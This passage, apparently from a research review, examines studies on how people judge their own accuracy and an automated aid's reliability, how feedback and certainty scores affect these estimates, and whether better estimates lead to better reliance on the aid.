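Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, measured how people judged both themselves and an aid, over more trials than TNO did. They recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants judged whether an image contained more orange or more blue pixels, with a split of only 51 to 49. They saw the aid's recommendation, agreed or disagreed with it, and then learned the true answer.

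Participants completed six blocks of 50 trials. For one group, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% in steps of 10 points, and for the other it fell from 100% to 50%. Every 10 trials, participants rated how much they agreed that they could trust the system and that they were confident in their abilities to perform the task.

Holland and Neyedli found no significant change from block to block in people's ratings of their trust in the aid or their self-confidence. They had expected trust to follow the aid's reliability and self-confidence to change early and then level off. People who started with the reliable aid trusted it more throughout, even when it had become no better than chance. Self-confidence was similar in the two groups.

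This is hard to explain with any version of the delta rule. By the end, both groups had seen the aid succeed 225 times and fail 75 times, but in opposite orders. With a learning rate of 0.03, people in the rising group should have ended up estimating about 97%, and people in the falling group about 53%. Instead, the falling group gave the higher ratings. First impressions seem to have mattered most here, whereas the latest answer had a strong effect on the students who sorted ships.

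The questions may account for much of the difference. Someone predicting the aid's next answer right after seeing whether its last one was correct will think about its recent record, while someone asked every 10 trials whether she can trust the system may repeat a general opinion. The participants' scores rose and fell with the aid's reliability, which suggests that they did not entirely ignore its performance or replace it with their own judgment. The scores changed more steeply in the group that had started with the reliable aid. Holland and Neyedli take this as a sign of complacency, in which an early good impression leads people to keep relying on an aid that has got worse.

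The test of the difference in trust between the groups has 452 degrees of freedom, far too many for 80 people, so it must have treated repeated ratings from the same person as independent, as the TNO analysis did. This makes the difference look more certain than it is. The lack of a significant change also does not show that ratings stayed constant.

The self-confidence result is only loosely relevant to the TNO finding. Participants saw the recommendation before they answered, so the feedback concerned only their aided answers, and their ratings on an agreement scale can't be checked against a true value. Their self-confidence may have stayed flat because they learned nothing about themselves, or because they had a reasonable opinion of their colour judgment from the start.

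Feedback may have made some difference to trust. In a related experiment without feedback, trust fell not only in the group whose aid got worse but also in the group whose aid improved from 50% to 100%. Trust rose in another group, whose aid improved from 70% to 100%. Starting with an aid that is right only half the time seems particularly damaging to trust, perhaps because people conclude that its advice is worthless and start ignoring it.

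### Seeing only part of the aid's record

This assumes that people see the aid's successes and failures in their true proportions. In one experiment they probably did not, and they overrated the aid. In *Cognitive Mechanisms for Calibrating Trust and Reliance on Automation*, Blaha, Lebiere and colleagues analysed data from 16 people who searched aerial images for a target. On each trial, participants chose between an automated assistant that pointed to a location at once but was right only 70% of the time, and another assistant that was always right but took five seconds to respond. Before choosing, participants saw how old the automated assistant's data were, how many sensors it had, or both, and could learn from this to predict when it would fail.

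Each participant completed four conditions of 143 trials and estimated the automated assistant's reliability after each condition. When the assistant failed, its arrow disappeared from the screen, so participants could not miss the failure. Yet on average they overestimated its reliability, which was 70%.

Participants probably overestimated the assistant because they chose it mostly when it was going to work. Of 143 trials, it would succeed on about 100 and fail on about 43. If a participant picked it on 80 of the trials where it would succeed and 13 of those where it would fail (invented figures), she would see it succeed 86% of the time. An estimate of 86% would be accurate for the trials on which she used it but 16 points too high for the assistant overall. Blaha and colleagues built a computer model that stores each experience, gives recent ones more weight and blends similar ones to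 form an expectation. It overestimated the assistant in much the same way, even though they had given it no mechanism for trust. Like the participants' experience, the model's record includes only the outcomes of the choices it made.

An estimate of an aid's reliability can also stay too low when people see its answers only if they ask for them. Someone who stops consulting the aid after a few early failures no longer sees its successes, while someone who overrates it keeps using it and sees its mistakes. In that situation, experience should correct over-trust more readily than under-trust. This can't explain the TNO result, because participants there saw the aid's answer on every trial, but it could make under-trust last much longer at work than in a laboratory.

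People may also see an answer without noticing that it is wrong. If someone mistakes half of the failures of an 80% reliable aid for successes, her estimate will settle at 90% even if she learns equally from the successes and failures she perceives, and further practice will keep it there. Seeing more cases should therefore bring her estimate closer to 90%, while making errors easier to notice should lower the value it settles at. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines these two factors together, and considers how sensitive users' estimates are to an aid's reliability and how well calibrated they are.

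### Has anyone replicated the difference?

Replicating the TNO finding would require asking the same people at least twice what percentage of answers they and their aid had got right, comparing both estimates with the true figures, and testing whether one error shrank more than the other. The TNO study did not include that last test, and none of the later experiments described here included all three steps. The claim that practice corrects people's view of themselves but not of the aid therefore still rests on 40 people and two rounds of estimates.

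The part of the claim about the aid has some support. The students who sorted ships gave estimates that lagged behind the aid's true reliability, even though they saw the correct answer every time. But in most conditions the aid's reliability kept changing, and an estimate that lags will be too high after a decline and too low after an improvement. The TNO aid's reliability stayed the same, and people still underrated it. The participants who searched aerial images overrated an aid with the same 70% reliability after a similar number of trials, so repetition does not always leave people with too little trust in the aid.

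The part of the claim about people's estimates of themselves has less support. Self-confidence did not change reliably in Holland and Neyedli's experiment, but that does not show whether participants' confidence matched their accuracy. The face-matching participants judged themselves less accurately with practice, but they had no feedback to learn from.

The ship experiments come closest to a proper test. The students stated their confidence in every classification before they saw the aid's recommendation, and the experimenters knew whether each classification was correct. Those records could show whether confidence moved closer to accuracy between the first 40 ships and the last 40, and whether it did so faster than the estimates of the aid. The test would be cleanest in the condition where the aid stayed at 75% throughout. The students rated their confidence in individual classifications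 but gave a more general expectation about the aid, so a difference between the two could still come from the questions. But the test would include four times as many ships as one of those phases, with answers to both questions for each ship.

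## Which kinds of feedback correct which estimate?

The TNO participants had to keep count in their heads of how often they and the aid had been right. A program could easily do this work, and it could tell people about:

- their own results ("you got 13 of the last 20 right")
- the aid's results ("the aid got 14 of the last 20 right")
- both sets of results
- the aid's certainty in each case ("90% sure" beside one answer, "60% sure" beside another)

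An aid can show a certainty score before anyone knows the correct answer, so the score is available even in jobs where results come late or never. It helps only if the aid's correct answers tend to get higher scores than its wrong ones.

Feedback on either the person or the aid often reveals something about the other. Suppose a task has two possible answers and a student learns that hers was wrong. If she remembers that the aid disagreed with her, she can work out that it was right. She can therefore learn how reliable the aid is from feedback on her own answers, but she has to infer each of the aid's results and keep count. If feedback on the aid corrects her estimate of the aid more than feedback on her own answers does, this is probably because it saves her that work or draws her attention to the aid.

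### Feedback on the automation or on the operator

Sarter and Lu (2019), in *Feedback on system or operator performance*, had two groups of ten people identify targets with the help of automation. One group received feedback on the automation's performance, and the other received feedback on their own performance. In four scenarios, the automation's reliability changed by different amounts and for different lengths of time.

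People who received feedback on the automation adjusted their estimates of its reliability faster, especially when the change was large and long-lasting. The type of feedback did not affect their trust ratings or performance. Sarter and Lu suggest that trust and performance are closely linked, and that trust matters more for reliance than perceived reliability does.

With ten people in each group, an experiment has a good chance of detecting only very large differences, of about 1.3 standard deviations. Finding no effect on trust and performance is therefore weak evidence that the feedback had none. The result for perceived reliability concerns how fast people notice a change, so feedback that speeds up adjustment might not remove a lasting error like the one at TNO.

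The quality-control experiment in Tel Aviv tested feedback on people's final decisions. In it, 80 students sorted products with an aid that was right 90% or 70% of the time. During the main block of 200 trials, half of the students with each aid saw after every decision whether they had been right, while the rest got no feedback. All of them had received feedback in training, on 60 trials without the aid and 80 with it, so the experiment compared continued feedback with feedback that stopped after training.

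The experimenters measured how well students distinguished faulty products from intact ones. The accuracy figures below are converted from that measure, on the assumption that students favoured neither answer.

| Aid | Feedback in the main block | Confidence in one's decisions (1 to 5) | Accuracy with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | Yes | 4.0 | about 89% |
| Right 90% of the time | No | 3.2 | about 84% |
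| Right 70% of the time | Yes | 3.3 | about 79% |
| Right 70% of the time | No | 3.0 | about 79% |

Feedback made students more confident (*F*(1, 76) = 10.38, *p* = .002), although the experimenters had thought it might correct overconfidence. It did not change their trust in the aid, which averaged 3.33 for the better aid and 2.25 for the worse one, but it made them follow both aids more. This raised accuracy by about 5 points with the better aid and made no difference with the worse one.

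Feedback on the students' own decisions appeared to change their view of themselves but not of the aid, as practice seemed to do at TNO. This is uncertain because the students were rating their confidence in decisions they had made with the aid's help. Those with the better aid had good reason to feel more confident, since they were getting more answers right. In an earlier block without an aid, confidence was nearly the same with feedback (3.45) and without it (3.40). We also can't tell from these ratings whether either confidence or trust became more accurate.

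### Three ways to correct self-confidence

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, worked on self-confidence alone, without an AI. They recruited 241 people online and showed them profiles of Americans, with eight facts such as age, occupation and weekly working hours. Participants predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year and stated how confident they were, from 50% to 100%. Everyone first did 10 cases without learning the answers. Four groups then did another 20 cases under different conditions:

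- *Counter-reasons* (57 people). Before stating their confidence, participants named the facts in the profile that favoured the other answer, and the most likely reason if they were wrong.
- *Betting* (67 people). Participants could stake up to 10 coins on each prediction. They started with 200 coins, which were worth $1 in total.
- *Feedback* (55 people). Participants did 20 extra cases before the main ones. After each extra case they saw the correct answer and whether their confidence had matched it, and at the end they saw their average confidence beside their accuracy. They received no feedback on the main cases.
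- *Control* (62 people). Participants only made predictions and stated their confidence.

The outcome measure was *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers calculate it by grouping a person's answers by confidence, taking the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose someone is 60% sure of ten answers and gets eight right, then is 90% sure of another ten and gets seven right. Her confidence and accuracy both average 75%, so her calibration error is zero. But her ECE is 20 points, because her confidence was 20 points too low on the first ten answers and 20 points too high on the others.

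Expected calibration error was significantly lower in the counter-reasons and feedback groups than in the control group. Betting made no significant difference, perhaps because the largest possible stake was worth only five cents. People in the control group had the worst calibration but considered their confidence more appropriate than people in the counter-reasons and feedback groups considered theirs, so people evidently can't feel whether their confidence is well calibrated.

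The counter-reasons group improved without learning any results. This fits Brenner and colleagues' view that confidence in a single case depends mainly on the balance of arguments. But looking for reasons to doubt an answer probably only lowers confidence. This suits overconfident people, but it might worsen the estimates of people who already underrate themselves. Feedback can correct errors in either direction. Participants also found searching for counter-reasons more demanding than the other conditions.

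Better self-knowledge may not fully explain the lower ECE, because all three groups also made more accurate predictions than the control group. If someone is 80% sure on average and right 65% of the time, practice that raises her accuracy to 75% while her confidence stays the same cuts the gap from 15 points to 5, even though she has learned nothing about herself. The feedback group had practised on 20 more cases than the others and had seen the correct answers to them. A fairer comparison group would do the same extra cases and see the answers, but receive no information about their confidence.

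In another experiment, Ma and colleagues gave 57 people the feedback session and 60 people none, then had both groups work with an AI that was right 75% of the time. ECE for participants' first answers, given before they saw the AI's, was again lower in the feedback group. This group's first answers were also more accurate, averaging 78%, slightly better than the AI. The feedback group gave fewer wrong final answers when the AI was right, which Ma and colleagues count as less under-reliance, but this count also falls when people know the answer before seeing the AI's. When participants disagreed with the AI, the feedback group did not switch to the AI's answer significantly more or less often, and was not right significantly more often.

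### Can 20 cases show people how good they are?

*Beyond Awareness* (Cau and Spano, 2025) used the same task and nearly the same feedback, but its results were less encouraging. In its second study, 159 people did 20 cases with feedback after each one, then saw a summary that labelled them overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. Afterwards they did 20 more cases, some people without an AI and others with one of two kinds of AI support. Among people without an AI, neither accuracy nor ECE improved from the first 20 cases to the second 20.

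This does not necessarily contradict Ma and colleagues, who compared people who had received feedback with people who had not. Cau and Spano compared the same people's results during and after feedback. If the feedback worked within the first few cases, the results during feedback already included part of the improvement. But a strong effect that built up over all 20 cases should still have appeared.

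The feedback may also be too crude, because it judges each answer separately. Ma and colleagues tell participants they were overconfident whenever they gave a wrong answer with high confidence, and underconfident whenever they gave a right answer with low confidence. But someone who is 80% sure should be wrong one time in five, and someone who is 60% sure should be right more often than not. The AI in their experiments was well calibrated. It gave ten answers at about 90% confidence and got nine right, and gave ten at about 60% and got six right. By this rule, it was overconfident once and underconfident six times. A person who acted on such labels would try to correct confidence that was already accurate.

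The summary avoids this mistake but is based on little data. Cau and Spano call people well calibrated if their average confidence is within 5 percentage points of their accuracy, but with only 20 cases, a single answer changes accuracy by 5 points. Someone who has a 60% chance of being right in each case, and knows it, will get the wrong label about half the time by chance.

ECE has the same problem. If a perfectly calibrated person spread 20 answers evenly over confidence levels of 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95%, her ECE would average about 16 points by chance alone. Using fewer levels would lower this figure, but a large part of the measured error can still be noise. In Cau and Spano's first study, with 128 people, ECE averaged about 20 points. Cau and Spano offered a bonus to anyone who scored below 5 points, but hardly anyone could do that without luck.

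Chance can't explain the overconfidence in that study, though, because it would have produced errors in both directions. Participants received feedback after each of 20 cases and were right 61% of the time. Average confidence was more than 5 points above accuracy for 116 of them and more than 5 points below for only one. These averages include the first cases, before the feedback could have had much effect, so they don't show how confident people were at the end.

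### A tutorial for people who misjudge themselves

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, asked people for an overall estimate, as the TNO researchers had done. Their 249 participants answered logic questions with four options each. On every question they gave an answer, saw an AI's answer, and could then change their own. They answered six questions, then four, then another six. The AI was right on four questions in each set of six. After each of these sets, participants estimated how many of their final answers were correct.

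Half the participants received a tutorial on the four questions in between. It showed them the correct answer and, if they had chosen another, explained why the correct one was right and theirs was wrong. The other half answered the same four questions without feedback. Some participants in each half also saw highlighted phrases meant to explain the AI's answers, but these made no significant difference.

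He and colleagues looked at the 87 people in the tutorial groups who had misjudged their score on the first set. Their estimates were off by an average of 1.67 questions out of six (28 percentage points) before the tutorial and 1.14 (19 points) after it (*p* < .001). Both those who had underrated themselves and those who had overrated themselves improved significantly. Their trust in the AI barely changed, from 3.00 to 3.02 on a five-point scale (*p* = .95), although the AI had got only two of the four tutorial questions right.

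The effects on their final answers were less welcome:

| First estimate of oneself | People | Accuracy before the tutorial | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 37 | 73% | 55% |
| Too high | 50 | 46% | 51% |

The drop among people who had underrated themselves was highly significant, but the rise among the others was not significant (*p* = .075). After the tutorial, people who had overrated themselves were right more often when they disagreed with the AI (41%, up from 27%), but this result missed the strict significance threshold that He and colleagues had set because they were testing several hypotheses. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial taught people who had underrated themselves that they were better than they had thought, and that some then felt superior to the AI. Seeing the AI make mistakes may also have made them less willing to use it.

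Much of this has a simpler explanation. He and colleagues selected these people because their first estimates were wrong, and with only six questions, an estimate can be wrong by chance. A hypothetical student might have a 57% chance of getting each question right, close to the study's average, and always estimate that she got three out of six, without ever learning anything. Her estimate will be exactly right about 29% of the time. When it is wrong, it will be off by 1.4 questions on average, but on the next set it will be off by only 1.0 on average, because that average includes the times she is exactly right.

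Luck would also make her look as if a tutorial had harmed her. She underrates herself only on sets where she gets at least four questions right, and her accuracy on those sets averages 74%. On the next set it falls back to 57%. In the study, the accuracy of people who underrated themselves fell from 73% to 55%. The accuracy of those who overrated themselves rose by only 5 points, perhaps because many of them were weak at these questions and not just unlucky.

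Comparing these changes with those in participants who had no tutorial could show how much was luck, but He and colleagues tested the changes only within the tutorial groups. When they compared everyone who had the tutorial with everyone who did not, accuracy on the second set did not differ significantly (*p* = .12). They think the tutorial helped some people and harmed others, and that these effects cancelled out. But it may have had little effect on either group, so it is too early to conclude that correcting a low self-estimate makes people worse at using an AI.

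Self-estimates improved while trust stayed the same, which resembles the TNO finding. But these participants were selected because they misjudged their first score, so they would tend to judge their second more accurately by chance alone. They were not selected for their opinion of the AI, so this effect does not apply to trust. Their self-estimates were also partly judgments of the AI, because they concerned answers given after seeing its advice.

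### Showing how certain the aid is

Ma and colleagues tested certainty scores in an experiment with 94 people, using the income task and the same kind of AI. Fifty people saw the AI's answers with a certainty score for each, and 44 saw only the answers. The scores were well calibrated, so their average, 75%, was also a correct estimate of the AI's overall accuracy. The AI was right in 15 of the 20 cases.

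Seeing the scores made no significant difference to accuracy or to the calibration of people's own confidence. People who saw them gave more wrong answers when the AI was right and fewer when it was wrong. They seem to have followed the AI less overall, because using the scores to separate its good answers from its bad ones should have reduced both kinds of mistake. Ma and colleagues suggest that the scores reminded people that the AI was uncertain. But they did not ask participants how often they thought the AI was right, so we don't know whether the scores corrected an estimate that had been too high or lowered one that had been accurate.

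The readers in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment did benefit when an explanation's wording matched the language model's certainty. Most of them knew too little to check the answers, whereas anyone can guess what a 45-year-old sales manager earns. A certainty score may help most when people have little else to judge by. Both experiments dealt with single answers, though, and neither shows how certainty scores affect people's overall estimate of the aid's reliability.

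Seeing how confident an aid is can also change people's confidence in themselves. Cau and Spano describe an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence moved towards the confidence an AI displayed, and stayed there when they went back to deciding alone. In Cau and Spano's own second study, people who gave a first answer and then saw the AI's answer and confidence finished with better-calibrated confidence, as measured by ECE, than people without an AI. Cau and Spano attribute this to people adopting the AI's answers and confidence without judging either very critically.

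When a person adopts an AI's confidence as her own, her calibration depends on the AI's. If a well-calibrated AI is 60% sure and she lowers her confidence from 85% to 60% to match, her calibration may improve even though she knows no more about her own ability. Copying an AI that was always 95% sure could presumably make her calibration worse. ECE can't show whether someone has learned how reliable she is or is just repeating the AI's figure.

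Cau and Spano also tried adapting the support to each person's results on the first 20 cases. For example, an overconfident person who was less accurate and less confident than the AI saw the AI's answer immediately when the AI was confident, and not at all when the AI was unsure. This adaptive support improved accuracy compared with no AI but did not significantly reduce expected calibration error (ECE).

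### What the studies leave unmeasured

The table lists the measures behind the findings above. A dash means that those findings include no such measure.

| Study | What people learned about | Measure of oneself | Measure of the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarter and Lu | Their own results or the aid's | – | Perceived reliability, trust rating |
| Quality-control experiment in Tel Aviv | Their own final decisions | Confidence rating | Trust rating |
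| Ma and colleagues, 241 people | Their own results, in one group only | Item confidence | No aid |
| Ma and colleagues, 117 people | Their own results, and the aid's certainty | Item confidence | Behaviour only |
| Ma and colleagues, 94 people | The aid's certainty | Item confidence | Behaviour only |
| He and colleagues | Correct answers to four questions | Overall estimate, of aided answers | Trust rating |
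| Cau and Spano, 159 people | Their own results, and in some groups the aid's certainty | Item confidence, overall estimate | Trust rating, behaviour |

Only Sarter and Lu report how feedback affected people's estimate of the aid's reliability, and none of the findings covers the accuracy of both that estimate and people's estimate of their own reliability. We therefore can't say whether feedback on people's own results leaves their estimate of the aid too low, as practice appeared to do at TNO. We also can't say whether correcting people's self-confidence helped them judge the gap between their own reliability and the aid's more accurately, because that also depends on how wrong they were about the aid.

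The participants also started with different errors. Most people who predicted incomes were overconfident in single answers, whereas the TNO participants underestimated their own overall reliability. A method that works on the income task has not been shown to raise a low overall estimate of oneself, let alone a low estimate of an aid.

None of these experiments gave people a running score for themselves and another for the aid. The TNO task would suit such a test. Some participants could see both scores, some only one, and some neither. After each block, the scores would be hidden and everyone would estimate both percentages. If participants who had just read that the aid got 70 out of 100 right still put it at 63%, poor counting could not explain why they underrated it.

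## Do better estimates lead to better use of the aid?

Suppose running scores worked perfectly, and a person knew that she was right 70% of the time and her aid 80%. If the task has two possible answers and she and the aid make errors independently, as in the earlier example, they disagree in 38 cases out of 100. The aid is right in 24 of those, or about 63%.

She gets 80 answers right if she sides with the aid every time. If she knew who was right in each disagreement, she would get 94, since she and the aid are both wrong in only 6 cases. Overall estimates cannot take her from 80 to 94, because they are the same in every case. She knows from them that the aid is right in 24 of the 38 disagreements, but she doesn't know which 24 those are.

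Good item confidence would take her part of the way. Suppose her answers fall into five equal groups in which she is right 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, and she can tell which group an answer belongs to. The aid is right 80% of the time in every group. She should then overrule the aid only when she is 90% sure (at 80% the choice makes no difference). This gives her 82 correct answers in 100.

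The table shows what happens if she underrates the aid by 15 points.

| How she settles a disagreement | She rates the aid correctly, at 80% | She rates the aid at 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Compares her two overall estimates | 80% correct | 70% correct |
| Compares her confidence in this answer with the aid's reliability | 82% correct | 80% correct |
| Knows who is right | 94% correct | 94% correct |

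The same underestimate lowers her accuracy by 10 points if she makes one decision for all cases, but by only 2 if she decides case by case (the second row), because it then affects only those answers of hers whose chance of being right is between 65% and 80%. Accurate overall estimates therefore help most when people don't distinguish between cases. But the second row assumes that her confidence in each answer is accurate, and people are often overconfident in single answers. If she rated the aid correctly but felt 15 points too sure of every answer, she would again get 80% right. If she also underestimated the aid, she would keep nearly all her own answers.

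### What counts as good use?

Researchers often call reliance appropriate when a person accepts the aid's right answers and rejects its wrong ones. In the example, only someone with 94 correct answers would meet that standard. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that this definition leads to contradictions. People who do worse with an AI than the AI does alone seem to rely on it too little. Yet researchers who count the errors often find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong recommendations, which looks like relying on the AI too much.

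Guo and colleagues propose two other yardsticks. Their baseline is the score from always following either the person or the aid, whichever is better, which is 80% in the example. Their benchmark is the best score anyone could expect with the information available in each case, which is 82% for the person with five levels of confidence.

They also divide the shortfall from the benchmark into two parts. If this person sides with the aid in a random half of the disagreements, she gets 75% right, 7 points below the benchmark. If she had sided with it just as often, but where her own answers were weakest, she would have got about 80%. So about 2 of the 7 points come from relying on the aid too seldom, and 5 from relying on it in the wrong cases. Better overall estimates might change how often she relies on the aid, but they would not help her pick the cases. When Guo and colleagues applied this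 method to three earlier experiments with AI, they found sources of loss in each that the original interpretation had missed.

The aid's certainty scores can also help a person decide when to follow it, if they separate its right answers from its wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) calls this ability metacognitive sensitivity and derives conditions under which people do better with a less accurate AI that has more of it. For example, an aid might give half its answers with high certainty and half with low, and be right 98% of the time on the first half and 58% on the second, which is 78% overall. A person who is right 70% of the time in every case can follow this aid when its certainty is high and otherwise keep her own answer, and she will be right 84% of the time. With an aid that is right 80% of the time and always gives the same certainty score, she would be right 80% of the time if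 she always followed it. Someone who knew only the two aids' overall reliability would choose the second, even though the first would help her more. *Beyond Accuracy* also reports an experiment with perceptual judgments that supports these predictions.

### Knowing that the aid is better and choosing oneself

Sometimes people make a single choice about whether to rely on an aid for many cases. Accurate estimates of their own and the aid's overall reliability should then be enough. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, describe experiments from 1999 that gave students such a choice. The students saw about 200 slides of terrain for three quarters of a second each. For each slide, they decided whether a soldier was present and rated their confidence before seeing an automated aid's answer. After the last slide, the experimenters told some of them how many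 errors they and the aid had made.

The students could then earn a 50-cent cafeteria coupon for each correct answer on ten random trials, and had to choose whether their own answers or the aid's would count. Even among students who had learned that the aid was far better, 81% chose their own answers. In a similar experiment by Moes and colleagues, 67% of students ignored an aid after learning that it had made half as many errors as they had.

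The choice cost them little. If a student is right 80% of the time and her aid 90%, ten trials earn her an average of $4.00 with her own answers and $4.50 with the aid's. Some students may have thought it worth 50 cents to rely on their own answers. Others may have disbelieved the error counts or thought them a poor guide. In one of the experiments, 23% of participants explained their choice by saying that they trusted the aid less than themselves. People who see the right figures through feedback may still not adopt them.

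Dzindolet and colleagues contrast these results with an experiment in which students saw the aid's answer before giving their own. The probability of an error was .27 when the aid was wrong and .13 when it was right, regardless of the aid's reliability. They conclude that these students over-relied on the aid more than they under-relied on it. But anyone who gives an aid's advice some weight will tend to make more errors when it is wrong. A person who always followed an aid that was right 90% of the time would make an error every time the aid did and at no other time, yet for most people that would be an excellent policy. The two experiments also measured different things: one recorded an answer to each slide, and the other a single choice about payment. The contrast is therefore weak evidence that seeing the aid's answer first turns under-reliance into over-reliance.

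Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, distinguish three reasons for choosing the worse option. An operator may not realize that she has a choice. She may misjudge how good the options are, which they call an *appraisal error*. Or she may know which option is better and still choose the other, which they call an action error and later work calls an *intent error*. Better estimates can prevent appraisal errors but not intent errors.

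In *Effects of Human—Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task*, Beck, McKinney and colleagues (2009) designed an experiment to isolate intent errors. Everyone learned how many errors they and an automated device had made in detecting targets. One group then chose between relying on the device and relying on their own performance, and the other between the device and another person. Beck and colleagues expected the first group to avoid the device more because its members had a personal stake in the choice. They call this a John Henry effect, after the steel driver of American folklore who raced a steam drill.

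People choosing between the aid and themselves were more likely to reject the aid, both when it was the better option and when it was the worse one. They seem to have added a bonus to their own performance when comparing the two, which hurt them when the aid was better and helped them when it was worse. With a bonus of 15 points, a person would reject an aid that was 10 points better than she was, even if both her estimates were exact. Correcting a low estimate of the aid would change her choice only if it raised the aid's perceived lead above 15 points.

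This interpretation assumes that both groups believed the error counts to the same degree. A person who thinks she had bad luck or is about to improve may expect to beat the device despite its better record. That would be an appraisal error, which is more likely when people choose between the device and themselves than when they choose between the device and a stranger. To separate the two kinds of error, an experimenter would have to ask people, after the feedback and just before the choice, how often they expect each option to be right. Anyone who then chose the option they had rated lower would be making an intent error.

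If people relied on their own judgment instead of the aid's only because little was at stake, larger rewards should lead to better choices. In *The Impact of S1 Versus S2 Thinking on Automation Usage Decisions*, a thesis that Beck supervised, Cornelius (2015) used a simulation of soldiers deciding whether to fire and gave zero, three or six credit points for a correct decision. Some participants could get advice from a machine that never made errors. Having the machine reduced errors, but the number of points made no significant difference. Six points may have been too small a reward to matter.

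People can also fail to act on good information when an aid gets worse. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, participants looked for potholes with the help of a drone's automatic inspection. In bad weather, the inspection became less reliable than the participants themselves, and an on-screen indicator showed the decline. Participants who got no further prompt kept using the inspection about as much as before. Other groups received a cue when their behaviour suggested that they trusted the drone too much or too little. In bad weather, people who got a verbal cue distinguished potholes from intact road significantly better than people who got none. Accuracy was also higher in the groups with cues, but not significantly so. A prompt at the moment of choice may therefore help when an indicator alone does not, but this experiment concerned over-reliance, and it is uncertain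 whether a cue would work as well on people who prefer their own answers.

### Are well-calibrated users more effective?

*Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?* (Merritt, Lee and colleagues, 2015) examined whether people with better-calibrated trust performed better on a task with an automated aid. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* cites work by Merritt and colleagues to support the point that people's trust may not predict how well they detect an aid's failures.

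Better estimates may not lead to better use of the aid, because knowing how often the aid fails does not tell a user when it has failed. A user who knows that her aid is wrong 20% of the time still has to find the wrong answers, and for that she needs some knowledge of the task or of where the aid tends to fail. If people with more accurate estimates do perform better, the estimates may be helping them use the aid well, or people who understand the task may be better at both.

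Relative trust partly predicts behaviour. The students who sorted ships accepted advice more often when they rated the aid above their own confidence, and the face-matching participants who saw a larger gap in the system's favour gained somewhat more from it. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, found a similar pattern in a warehouse task and a hostile-ship detection task, where people used the automation more when their trust in it was high and their self-confidence was low.

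But Patton also concluded from earlier research that trust and use do not correlate strongly enough for one to stand in for the other. Workload is one reason. In her last experiment, people's use of the automation depended on how heavy their workload felt, as well as on changes in the difference between trust and self-confidence. Two operators with identical and perfectly accurate estimates could therefore use the same aid differently because one felt busier.

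Even so, *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues*, which reports the experiment with simulated X-rays, suggests that underestimating a technical aid may partly explain why people who use one often do worse than the aid alone. Its participants underestimated their aid, judging it on average to be right 77% of the time. This explanation is plausible for people who think they themselves are right more often than that, or who feel more than 77% sure of a particular answer. Anyone less confident should still have followed the advice, so the underestimate doesn't explain why they would do worse than the aid.

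### Adviser or trigger

The disagreements discussed so far were choices between two finished answers, the person's and the aid's. In many jobs, though, the aid's advice arrives while the person is still deciding, and it can influence her in more than one way. Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2022), in *Automated decision aids*, studied this with a simulated air traffic control task in which people had to detect aircraft that would come too close to each other. Participants worked with no aid, an aid that was right 75% of the time, or one that was right 95% of the time.

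Strickland and colleagues analysed the results with an *evidence accumulation model*. In this model, evidence for "conflict" and for "no conflict" builds up as a controller watches two aircraft, and she gives the answer whose evidence reaches its threshold first. The model has to fit people's response times as well as their choices, so it can distinguish two uses of an aid that might produce the same answers. The aid may serve as an adviser, so that its recommendation affects how she weighs what she sees but the evidence still comes from the aircraft. Or it may serve as a trigger, so that the recommendation itself counts as evidence and pushes her towards a response.

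Participants used the 75% aid mainly as an adviser. With the 95% aid, they also accumulated evidence directly from its recommendations, and people who trusted an aid more tended to do this more. Relying more directly on the more accurate aid is broadly sensible. A person should overrule a 95% aid only when she is more than 95% sure, so she loses little by relying on it directly, whereas she will more often have good reason to overrule a 75% aid. But the correlation with trust does not show that trusting people used their aids better, because the same readiness to follow that helps with a good aid would do harm with a poor one.

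Checking the advice also took effort. Participants made more errors when the aid was wrong than when they had no aid. When they rejected wrong advice and answered correctly, they took longer than on comparable decisions without an aid. An operator who is short of time may reasonably follow the aid, even though she could sometimes have corrected it.

Even with very reliable aids, people tend to be less accurate than the available information allows. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, compared people using a 93% reliable aid with seven statistical models of how two decision makers might combine their judgments. The best way to combine two judgments is to weigh their odds. An aid that is right 93% of the time has odds of about 13 to 1 in its favour, and a person who is 80% sure has odds of 4 to 1. When the two disagree, the odds are 13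 to 4 that the aid is right, or about 77%, provided their errors are independent and both answers were equally likely beforehand. Bartlett and McCarley note that operators often perform worse than this ideal. Patton cites their work among studies in which people using an aid were less accurate than the aid alone because they failed to recognize its correct recommendations.

### A program that decides whom to rely on

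If people keep poor tallies or don't act on them, a program could keep the tallies and act on them instead. Van Maanen and colleagues tested this idea in 2007 with the data from the TNO number task. Their program estimates how reliable the person and the aid are, then proposes the answer of whichever it rates higher.

It represents each estimate as a *Beta distribution*, a curve that shows how plausible every possible reliability from 0 to 100% is, given the record so far. If all values are equally plausible at the start, then after *s* right answers and *f* wrong ones the mean of the curve is

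(*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2).

For example, if the aid has been right in 14 of 20 trials and the person in 11, the means are 15/22 (68%) and 12/22 (55%), so the program would propose the aid's answer. After each trial, it updates both curves. Because it gives successes and failures the same weight, it doesn't have the lasting bias of a learner who counts errors double.

The program's decisions about whom to rely on were right 70% of the time, significantly more often than participants' own decisions (66%). Van Maanen and colleagues do not compare the program with the simplest alternative, following the aid on every trial. This rule would have done just as well, because the aid was designed to be right about 70% of the time. The table adds this rule and two other reference points, which are calculated from the accuracy of the participants and the aid, assuming their errors were independent.

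| Rule | Correct answers |
|---|---|
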